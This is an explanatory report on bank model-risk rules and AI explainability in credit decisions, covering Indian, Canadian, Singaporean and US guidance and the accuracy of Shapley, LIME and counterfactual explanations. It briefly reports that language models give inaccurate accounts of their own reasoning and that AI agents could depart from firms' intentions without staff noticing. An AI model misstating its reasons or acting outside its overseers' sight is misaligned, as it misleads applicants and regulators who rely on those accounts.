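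The RBI's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) covers banks, other lenders and credit bureaus. It defines models broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that sets loan prices. Under the draft, a firm is responsible for the results of every model it uses, including those it buys. It should validate a vendor's model independently, even if the vendor supplies its own validation or certificate. The risk committee of the firm's board should also monitor vendor models more closely, whatever their risk grade.

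The draft also covers contracts with vendors, because a firm can't validate a model it knows nothing about. The vendor should provide enough technical documentation for the firm to reasonably understand the model's design, assumptions and operation, and to validate it. The firm and its supervisor should both have audit rights, which they can use directly or through outside experts. The draft uses "should" throughout, but in its *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), the industry body DSCI tells its members that contracts "must" include these terms.

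If a vendor still won't disclose enough about an AI model, the firm should, under the draft, identify the risks this creates and reduce them, for example by limiting how it uses the model. A lender might use the model to sort applications into queues but not to refuse anyone. The draft doesn't specify how little disclosure is too little, or which uses should then be off limits, so a bank with a weak contract could argue that a modest restriction is enough. Other countries handle this problem differently. Japan's regulator accepts that a firm may have to validate a bought model using the best information available, while the UAE rule treats a vendor's method as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

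Under the draft, a firm should set an explainability threshold for every AI model, with higher thresholds for models that it relies on for material decisions or that significantly affect customers. Where full explainability isn't achievable, the firm should add controls, including more testing and validation, limits on use, and ways to check outputs before anyone acts on them. The firm also can't let one part of a model's risk grade cancel out another, so a simple model on which a great deal depends should still get a high grade.

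EconoTimes confirms that the issued guidance keeps independent validation, board committee approval of high-risk models, and human oversight. Its report doesn't mention the explainability thresholds or the limits on using models whose vendors disclose too little, so those details may have changed since June.

### Canada, Singapore and the insurance supervisors

Other authorities have adopted parts of the same approach, with different emphases.

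| Guidance | Status | On explanations | On bought models |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: RBI guidance | Draft in June 2026, issued in December 2026 | The firm sets thresholds and adds controls where it can't meet them in full | Own validation, documentation, audit rights, limits on use |
| Canada: guideline E-23 | Draft in 2023, final in 2025, takes effect in May 2027 | In the draft, validators check that the relevant people can understand the model | Vendor models are covered |
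| Singapore: fairness and accountability principles, and a 2024 review of banks | In use | Customers can ask about AI decisions, appeal, and request a review | The review found that vendors' secrecy can make generative AI harder to explain |
| Insurance supervisors: 2025 paper | Published in July 2025 | Insurers explain outcomes, above all where customers or solvency are at stake | The insurer has to explain the systems it uses |

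Canada's draft was the most demanding as written. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite its requirement that it be possible to explain how an AI model reached an outcome, and they warn that deep learning and large language models could fail a strict reading of this. The Canadian supervisor has also published a more flexible approach with the Global Risk Institute, a research body, in which the level of explanation depends on what needs explaining, to whom, how much is at stake and how complex the model is. The two organisations also question whether complex models always predict better, which matters because a waiver makes sense only if they do. In July, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

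Singapore's principles give more weight to the customer's chance to object. In 2024 the country's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, found few established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI or judging their fairness. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk, under which firms would grade each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

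The International Association of Insurance Supervisors is more willing to suggest that firms choose another model. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary of its paper, an insurer could use only simple, explainable systems, or reserve complex ones for challenging and refining its traditional models. It could also use a complex system with an explanation tool such as Shapley values. The tool might show a driver that her record accounted for 40% of the influence on her premium, her type of car for 30% and her location for 20%. If the risk is high or the tool has limitations, the insurer could consider a simpler model. If it can't reach the desired level of explanation, it should document other measures, such as human oversight.

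### Who decides that a gap is limited

The waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose depends on judging whether a complex model performs better and how limited its explanations are. The first is easy to check, because a bank can count defaults. But as they acknowledge, there is no accepted measure of how complete or correct an explanation is, so "limited" has no numerical definition. A bank could report how often a simple set of rules agrees with its model, but Rudin's argument shows that even a high rate of agreement could leave many refused applicants with the wrong reasons.

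The bank usually makes the first judgement about how much explanation is needed. Under the Indian draft, it sets its own explainability thresholds, even though it also wants to use the model. Its independent validators may be its own employees. The supervisor can overrule the bank if the supervisor's staff know enough to see what is missing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that training these staff is "no trivial task", because even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand.

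The gains and losses also fall on different people. In the waiver example, the bank gains $500,000 a year, and some applicants get loans that the simpler model would have refused them. Applicants who are still refused receive a worse explanation, and they have no part in the decision to grant the waiver.

Supporters can reply that every alternative requires judgement too. Someone has to decide when a bank "fully" understands a method under the UAE rule, or when a reason is "specific" enough under US law. In Switzerland, the supervisor made the judgement itself. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, looked more closely at explainability where firms had to justify decisions to people such as clients or auditors. It examined what drove the results and how the application behaved under different conditions.

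A fixed threshold could also become outdated quickly. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers supported the PRA's approach, which sets principles and outcomes and leaves firms room to innovate. But firms benefit from that room, so their support is weak evidence that the approach protects customers. Supervisors could make waivers easier to trust by publishing each one with its reasons. Over time, this would show what they accept as a limited gap.

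### What compensating controls can replace

Whether a control can replace an explanation depends on the explanation's purpose. A limit on loan size or a capital floor may prevent large losses just as well as an explanation would, but neither helps an applicant discover someone else's late payment in her file.

Stability tests check whether a model gives similar answers to similar cases, but a model can be consistently wrong. The pneumonia models that treated asthma as a sign of low risk could easily have passed such a test.

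Monitoring has a different weakness in lending. A bank sees its losses within a few years if it approves people who default, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records could look excellent even if it turned away thousands of good borrowers. A bank can partly fix this by approving a small random sample of the people its model would refuse and seeing how many repay. This costs money, because more of them will default than usual, but it tests the refusals directly.

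### Regulators' doubts about human review

Human review appears in almost every list of compensating controls, but in 2026 several regulators questioned how much it can do. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. In a speech in June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further, saying that relying on a person to oversee all of AI agents' actions is "unlikely to be realistic" (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). The FSB warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly, according to GMA Network.

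Firms have similar doubts. In the Bank of England's February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said that keeping a person in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt AI agents. In *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, Jakubowski (2026) reported that industry participants thought traditional validation and control methods were also under strain.

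Many of these warnings concern agents that act quickly and in large numbers, such as those in trading and payments. An underwriter with half an hour for each mortgage file is in a much better position. But even slower reviews can add more mistakes than they correct. Suppose a model decides 10,000 applications and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers catch half of those mistakes, which leaves 100. If they also wrongly overturn 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 294 new mistakes, and the total rises from 200 to 394. To do more good than harm, they would have to overturn no more than about 1% of the correct decisions.

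Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and approve whatever the model recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. Someone who finds the model right 98 times out of 100 has little reason to examine the next file closely, and she may lose the skill to assess files herself. Both problems are worse when the model's recommendations come without explanations, because she can't tell whether the model misread a bank statement or detected something she overlooked.

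Supporters of the view have some answers. The Indian draft tells firms to consider automation bias and fatigue, to use reviewers with enough expertise to challenge a model, and to review their overrides periodically. A bank could also add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, still regards people as essential, according to Business Today's *Human oversight will remain critical even as banks embrace AI* (2026). He also thinks the banks that succeed with AI will be those that fully understand what they are deploying, so oversight supplements understanding rather than replacing it.

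Others would rely on several controls at once. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (June 2026), a working group on generative AI defined explainability by whether people can understand decisions and whether systems behave as intended. Its case study combined human review, adversarial testing (in which testers try to make the system fail), and records of decisions that an auditor can check.

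Software could also do some of the reviewing. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the FSB's report as a move in this direction, prompted by the limits on how much people can review. A second model could check every file without errors from fatigue. But the bank would have to validate that model too, and if both models came from the same vendor, they might well miss the same mistakes.

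## The view that testing results matters more than explaining them

People who hold this view would have a bank measure how often a model is wrong, how stable its answers are and how it treats different groups, and let the bank use the model if the results are good enough. They think a general duty to explain models mostly creates paperwork. Medicine offers a precedent, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. US bank regulators moved part of the way towards this position in 2026.

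### What a bank would measure

Suppose the bank in the loan example approved 1,000 borrowers whose estimated chance of default was 8%. About 80 should default. If 130 do, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. The bank can tighten its cut-off or stop using the model before anyone finds out why its estimates were wrong.

To check whether a language model's recommendations are stable, the bank could run the same application through it ten times, or change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the bank statements. If the recommendation switches between approval and refusal, the model isn't fit to assess applications, however good its stated reasons sound.

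Fairness tests compare a model's results across groups. Suppose a bank approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. It then trains a second model that leaves out the type of shop where people use their cards. With this model, the approval rates are 69% and 58%, and defaults barely rise. The bank has found a fairer model without explaining any refusals. This partly answers consumer advocates who say that a bank has to know which factors cause a gap, because the bank found the factor by experiment.

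Such an experiment is harder in practice. A bank that bought its model usually can't retrain it and would have to ask the vendor. US lenders also generally can't ask applicants about race except on mortgages, so for other loans a tester has to estimate race from names and addresses, and some estimates will be wrong.

### The case against a general duty to explain

Supporters of testing accept Rudin's point that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and they conclude that banks should rely less on explanations. If a readable model predicts worse, they would rather keep the model that predicts better and check its predictions.

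They then argue that a firm can satisfy a duty to explain with text that merely sounds right. A refusal letter that mentions high debt and a short credit history is believable whether or not those factors mattered, and the applicant can't check. Language models make such text very easy to produce. According to Debevoise, a language model will give reasons when asked, but they almost certainly won't be accurate. A regulator who counts explanations could therefore find one for every decision a bank makes and still learn very little about the model.

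The last step in the argument is the claim that explaining takes effort away from testing. If a validation team has 1,000 hours a year for a model and spends 600 writing and reviewing explanations, it has 400 left for tests. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a bank could hire more validators. Explanations can also show a team what to test. The researchers who saw that their pneumonia models treated asthma as a sign of lower risk knew at once where to look for errors. Whether explaining displaces testing depends on how firms spend their money.

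### Which explanations a bank can give

Much of the disagreement is about which of Debevoise's five kinds of explanation a bank should provide. When one of the law firm's lawyers used ChatGPT to make a picture for its blog, the lawyers knew almost nothing about why the model chose a particular font, but nobody needs to know that for a picture.

A loan is a more serious matter, but a human loan officer can't explain much more than a language model can:

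| Kind of explanation | Language model that recommends a refusal | Loan officer who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Process: who did what | The bank can give it | The bank can give it |
| Design: what the system is for and how it works in outline | The bank can give an outline | The bank can describe her training and its lending rules |
| Data: what information went in | The applicant's file, but little about the training text | The applicant's file, but not all the past cases she has in mind |
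| Rationale: the main factors | The model will state some, which may be wrong | She will state some, which may be wrong |
| Model: the exact mechanism | Nobody can give it | Nobody can give it |

Debevoise questions whether a loan officer knows how much her view of the economy affected a lending decision, or why she doubted that an applicant's side income would last. In the firm's own hiring, lawyers who interviewed the same student may give different reasons for wanting to hire her, and nobody could say how much her grades or body language counted. The firm can still name the main reasons for its offer, and it thinks that is enough. It compares this to treating someone who caught a virus at a party after a week of bad sleep. The doctor doesn't need to trace what each immune cell did.

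Debevoise concludes that, for most decisions generative AI would make, AI can already match the level of explanation expected of people. But its closing example assumes a résumé-scoring tool that can report the two factors that weighed most heavily. If that report is true, the tool explains its scores about as well as a human reviewer would. Debevoise concedes in the same article, however, that a language model's account of itself is probably false. The comparison is therefore more convincing for a model whose main factors a bank can reliably establish than for one that writes out reasons when asked.

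The comparison also supports testing in a way that Debevoise doesn't pursue. A bank manager can judge a loan officer by the reasons in her files, but also by how many of her borrowers default and whether she refuses some groups more often than her colleagues do. Supporters of testing want the bank to judge a model in the same way, with far more decisions to examine.

### The US guidance of 2011 and its replacement

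For 15 years, US regulators' main guidance on bank models was that banks should both understand and test them. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance in April 2011. It became known by its Fed label, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, people independent of a model's developers had to review its design and theory, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded that it was a rule.

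On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which is SR 26-2 at the Fed and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, and its examiners' handbook on model risk.

Regulators expect the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance mentions interpretability once, as an option. Validators normally assess whether a model's design makes sense, but where evaluating the theory isn't practical, the bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with other models. A bank could therefore check boosted trees against its old scorecard without producing Shapley values. The guidance discusses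 comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes at more length. Regulators also accept that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is finished, in which case the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a vendor's model. They still regard validation as important, whether the bank's staff or outsiders do it. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, data and performance, then checking over time that it remains accurate and fit for its purpose. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes these expectations as more streamlined than those of 2011.

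SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe. But an American bank that never learned how its vendor's model works would face no criticism for departing from the guidance, whereas the UAE central bank would treat the method as unfit for use. SR 26-2 gives testing more space than explanation but requires neither, so it only partly satisfies people who want banks to test more.

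The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A large bank can consult the guidance when it buys boosted trees from a vendor, but if it buys a language model to recommend refusals, it has to work out controls from its general risk management. The American Bankers Association, the banking industry's main trade group, welcomed the guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation. The American Banker piece agreed that the old framework didn't suit language models, but said that removing it without a replacement was risky.

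FINOS, a foundation that promotes open-source software in finance, points out that fair lending law and the duty to give reasons for refusals still apply despite the exclusion. A lender that uses a language model now answers to a different set of authorities and can no longer defend the model under a single framework.

The agencies promised in April to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The request was still planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies appear not to have made it by early December.

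Examiners haven't waited for the answers and were asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reported in September, in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a common set of questions, document requests and risk tiers that their examiners may use.

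### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI (Bulletin 2026-54). Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" to mean everything previously called artificial intelligence. It is mainly for generative AI and agents, since SR 26-2 covers other models. The OCC wrote it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

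The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars:

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | How it might apply to the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank permits the system to do | It may summarise files but not refuse anyone |
| Risk | What happens if an output is wrong | A good applicant loses a loan |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | An underwriter approves every refusal |
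| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | A named executive sees its error rates each month |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures, recovers and keeps working | Staff go back to the old scorecard |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Test results, logs and internal audits |

Under the framework, a bank may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This avoids the irony Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noticed in the British approach, where opacity itself raises a model's risk grade.

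Explainability keeps a limited role in the framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it among nine factors that could affect a system's risk classification, such as whether a decision can be reversed. Its compliance section also warns that opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law. But explainability has no component of its own, while testing, performance monitoring and documentation each do. The monitoring component covers rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance, which matters because a good average can hide a few terrible decisions.

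The framework places no new duties on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Morrison Foerster thinks banks can still learn from it what examiners may ask. Better Markets objected that the framework does too little for loan applicants, and that complaint has some merit because the framework creates no duty to act on a bad test result.

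### Who has to act on a bad result

The main objection to this view is that testing protects applicants only if someone has to act on the results. The bank in the example knows that it approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and that another model would narrow the gap at almost no cost. It could still file the results and keep using its current model.

Until July 2026, federal credit rules gave the bank a strong reason not to. Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which means a worse outcome for a protected group under a rule that doesn't mention the group. A lender whose policy had this effect could break the law without intending to discriminate, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The bank's second model would have been strong evidence that the bank could meet its need in a less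 harmful way.

The CFPB removed this liability in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The effects test is another name for disparate impact. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so the bank still couldn't choose a factor in order to exclude Black applicants.

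Federal agencies have also changed what they look for. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and looked instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence may be hard to find when a model has learned a pattern that nobody at the bank chose. The OCC has dropped disparate impact from its guidance and postponed upcoming fair lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ECOA against many lenders that aren't banks, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

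Supervisors may also find it harder to press banks about other problems. In October the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was mainly concerned about security, but the policies could also affect an examiner who finds a badly tested credit model.

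US law is therefore nearly the opposite of what supporters of testing want. Lenders must still give every refused applicant specific reasons, but federal credit rules no longer require them to correct unequal results they didn't intend.

The change may not last, because two lawsuits challenge it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes the first, whose plaintiffs include a business that helps lenders find and reduce bias in credit models. The National Urban League (a civil rights group) and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed the second on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their case, which includes evidence that in 2023 lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants,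 regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Since 2024, courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law.

Some duties to act also survive outside the ECOA. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, so a national lender can't safely ignore its test results. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims, and the CFPB's rule interprets only the ECOA. But the ECOA protects a lender that followed the CFPB's rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

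Supporters of testing can reply that explanations also need someone to act on them. An applicant who receives a letter explaining why she was refused still has to dispute an error, complain or sue. The letter can't show her that the bank refuses Black applicants more often than white ones, because that pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Regulators who are unwilling to act on unequal results won't become willing because applicants get better letters.

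A legislature could also attach consequences to test results more easily than to explanations. It could require a bank to suspend a model when defaults exceed the estimate by half, or to switch to a fairer model when the extra cost is below a set amount. A comparable rule for explanations would be hard to write without an accepted measure of their quality. This is a good argument for a stronger testing law, but it doesn't help applicants refused under the current one.

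Even a strict testing law would miss some mistakes. If 20 of 10,000 files contain a stranger's late payment, the mix-ups affect 0.2% of applicants and hardly change the model's error rate. Each of those 20 people needs to know that late payments counted against them. The most defensible version of this view would therefore drop the general duty to explain but keep the duty to tell refused applicants the main reasons, a duty Debevoise also accepts. Those reasons help applicants only if they are the ones that actually lowered the score.

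## Are the reasons given for a credit score accurate?

A bank that uses boosted trees instead of a scorecard has to calculate the reasons for a refusal with a post-hoc method, and the common methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. In tests on real credit data, the best methods usually picked out factors that mattered to the model. But a bank could often defend more than one factor as the most important, and the one it gives the applicant can depend on which method it chose.

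### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. In a credit model, they assign each input a share of the gap between the applicant's estimated risk and that of someone the bank compares her with.

A model with only two factors, high debt and a missed payment, might put the chance of default at 5% for someone with neither, 10% with high debt only, 15% with a missed payment only, and 40% with both. An applicant with both has a risk 35 percentage points higher than someone with neither. How much of that increase is attributed to debt depends on which factor is added first. If debt is added first, it raises the risk from 5% to 10%, or 5 points. If it is added after the missed payment, it raises the risk from 15% to 40%, or 25 points. The Shapley value is the average of the two, so debt's is 15 points. The missed payment adds 10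 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 20 points.

With more factors, the calculation averages over every possible order. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the Shapley value of factor j, d is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of the other factors. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The second bracket is the change in that average when factor j is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before j. With two factors, each share is one half.

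A scorecard with four factors has 16 such sets, but a model with 30 factors has over a billion. Software therefore usually approximates the values or uses shortcuts that work for decision trees. The most popular program is SHAP.

Debt alone adds 5 points and the missed payment alone adds 10. The other 20 points appear only when someone has both, and the Shapley method splits them equally between the two. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model determines that half of those points are due to debt.

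### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, uses a simpler formula that roughly matches the model for people similar to the applicant. The software makes many altered copies of her application, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula has one number for each factor, and these numbers are the explanation.

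Someone has to choose how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less similar to the applicant, and this choice can change LIME's results. The two-factor model has only four possible applicants. If all four get equal weight, LIME gives 15 points to debt and 20 to the missed payment, the same as the Shapley values. If the person with neither problem gets almost no weight, because she differs from the applicant in two ways, the figures rise to 25 and 30. The formula with these higher figures is exactly right for people who differ from the applicant in one way, but it predicts a default risk of −15% for someone with neither problem.

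To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for a small change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%. The applicant's risk would be 15% without the debt and 10% without the missed payment, so removing either one would get her approved. Both answers are correct, and the one she receives depends on how the software measures the size of a change. She can pay down a debt but can't undo a missed payment, so the answer about debt is more useful if she wants to reapply. If the missed payment belongs to a stranger with a similar name, she needs the answer about the missed payment so that she can dispute the error.

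### How the comparison changes the leading reason

Shapley values also depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. If it compares her with someone who also has a missed payment, her missed payment explains none of the difference in their scores, and debt gets all 25 points. The bank can also compare her with everyone who applied. Suppose 70% of applicants have neither problem, 15% have high debt only, 10% have a missed payment only, and 5% have both.

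| Comparison | Risk | Points for debt | Points for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with neither problem | 5% | 15 | 20 |
| Person with high debt only | 10% | 0 | 30 |
| Person with a missed payment only | 15% | 25 | 0 |
| Average over all applicants | 8.5% | 13 | 18.5 |

US rules give lenders some choice in how they select the reasons they report. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, describes two acceptable methods for a lender with a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can make the same comparison with the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

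In the two-factor model, the people who pass by the smallest margin have only a missed payment. Debt is the only reason for the applicant's refusal when she is compared with them, but the missed payment comes first when she is compared with all applicants. Comparing her with someone who has neither problem isn't on the list, but it would probably qualify because it puts the reasons in the same order as the comparison with all applicants.

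A lender can therefore follow the commentary and arrive at either leading reason. However, the commentary forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason. An applicant whose letter mentioned only debt could argue that the lender broke this rule, because she would have got the loan if she had not missed the payment.

The problem is older than machine learning. The woman in the first loan example had 10 points for late payments and 15 for card use. If people who barely passed averaged 25 and 35 on those factors, she fell further behind on card use. If all applicants averaged 48 and 38, she fell further behind on late payments. But anyone with the scorecard can see why the two comparisons give different results. In boosted trees, the effect of a late payment depends on the other factors, so choosing a comparison also means choosing which of those effects to count.

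### From attributions to a letter

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford, describes how lenders turn such figures into an adverse action notice. The lender first finds the factors that most raised the applicant's estimated risk compared with some baseline, then matches them to reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". If a model has separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, the lender may merge them into a single reason about mortgage delinquency.

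Mistakes can enter at both steps. Some tools rank factors by the size of their effect and ignore its direction, so they could list a factor that lowered the applicant's risk. Matching can also lose information, and Blattner and colleagues ask how much is lost when a lender reduces 100, 1,000 or 10,000 inputs to four phrases.

Sometimes a refusal doesn't come from the model. If a bank automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, the commentary requires the letter to give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but an underwriter then refuses her, the reasons must come from the underwriter's assessment. Even accurate Shapley values wouldn't explain the refusal in either case. The bank also can't meet its duty by copying the key factors behind a credit bureau's score, because those factors explain the score rather than the bank's decision.

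### FinRegLab's tests on credit models

Blattner and colleagues also tested how well explanation tools perform the first step. They trained models on credit bureau records from a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017. The simplest was a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for building scorecards. The complex ones used hundreds of factors and included boosted trees and a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations. The researchers then treated 3,000 credit card applicants with an estimated risk above 10% as refused. Five technology companies ran their own tools on these cases, and the researchers ran open-source ones. Each tool had to name four factors behind each refusal.

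Nobody knew the true reasons for a refusal, so the researchers checked the stated reasons with two indirect tests. In the matching test, they looked for another applicant as similar as possible on the four named factors. If those factors drove the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too. In the improvement test, they changed the four factors in the original applicant's favour and recorded how far her estimated risk fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four factors chosen at random.

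| Model and method | Matched applicants the model would approve (lower is better) | Refused applicants approved after the improvements (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex models, largest positive Shapley values | 4% | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Complex models, random factors | 33% | 2% |
| Logistic regression, largest positive Shapley values | 9% | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | 16% |
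| Logistic regression, random factors | 27% | 2% |

The best tools for complex models kept the four factors with the largest positive Shapley values, those that raised the risk most. They easily beat random choice and also passed a harder test, in which the researchers compared the named factors with the ones most closely correlated with them. LIME was barely better than chance on the complex models, and improving the factors it named slightly raised the estimated risk on average. It did much better on the logistic regression, perhaps because LIME's linear formula suits a simple model. A bank that moved from a scorecard to boosted trees and kept LIME could therefore start sending out much worse reasons without noticing.

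With the best tools, people who share the four named problems are almost always refused, yet fixing those problems gets only 13% of applicants approved. Blattner and colleagues explain this by noting that credit problems occur together. Someone who matches a refused applicant on late payments and card use will probably also have similar balances and a similar history of defaults, so the two are alike in many ways beyond the factors used to match them. The improvement test changes only four factors and leaves hundreds as they were. Many of the applicants were also already far above the cut-off. The four factors therefore describe well who the model refuses, but are a poor guide to what would get those applicants approved.

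To examine this last question separately, the researchers asked companies for a realistic path to approval within 12 months. For complex models, the suggested changes were often not enough to get approval unless the applicant made many of them or changed some factors by an impractical amount.

The researchers also compared the explanations that different tools gave. An applicant might apply to two banks that use the same complex model but explain it with different tools. If both tools select the largest positive Shapley values, their lists share 1.8 of the four factors on average. Most of the disagreement among the best tools disappeared when the researchers merged related factors into families. Lenders often merge factors this way already, so their letters may agree more than the 1.8 figure suggests.

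This study does not confirm that the reasons in lenders' letters are accurate, because the tests stopped before any letters were written. The data provider hid the names of some factors from the companies, so they could not turn those factors into reason codes. The models were also much less refined than the ones lenders use. The results are good evidence that some tools are better than others, but weaker evidence about how often a real letter is right.

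### Disagreement between methods and between models

Explanation methods can disagree even more outside FinRegLab's data. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ran four methods on one prediction from a boosted-tree model that used 12 facts about a person. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first fact, while a counterfactual method gave the most weight to the ninth. Krishna and colleagues (2024, cited by Günther and colleagues) also found that methods tend to give widely different results.

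There are even more counterfactual explanations to choose from. On a standard set of German credit data with 20 facts about each borrower, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. They also generated counterfactuals for a typical borrower with one model and tried them on another that had made the same decision about that borrower, and fewer than half still worked. An applicant who acts on a counterfactual could find that it no longer works after the bank updates its model.

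Some of this variety is harmless, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways, and their explanations should then differ. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on medical data that agreed on 94% of predictions. SHAP explained the models differently even for a patient on whom they agreed, which doesn't show that either explanation was wrong. Disagreement between methods about a single model is more worrying, although the methods measure different things. LIME describes how the model behaves for similar applicants, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but reply that somebody still has to choose which to measure.

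In one example, they trained a model properly on breast cancer data, and it was 96% accurate. They trained another on the same data with randomly assigned labels, so it had nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart. A validator therefore can't assume that a model has learned anything just because its chart of factors looks sensible.

### Proofs about what an attribution can reveal

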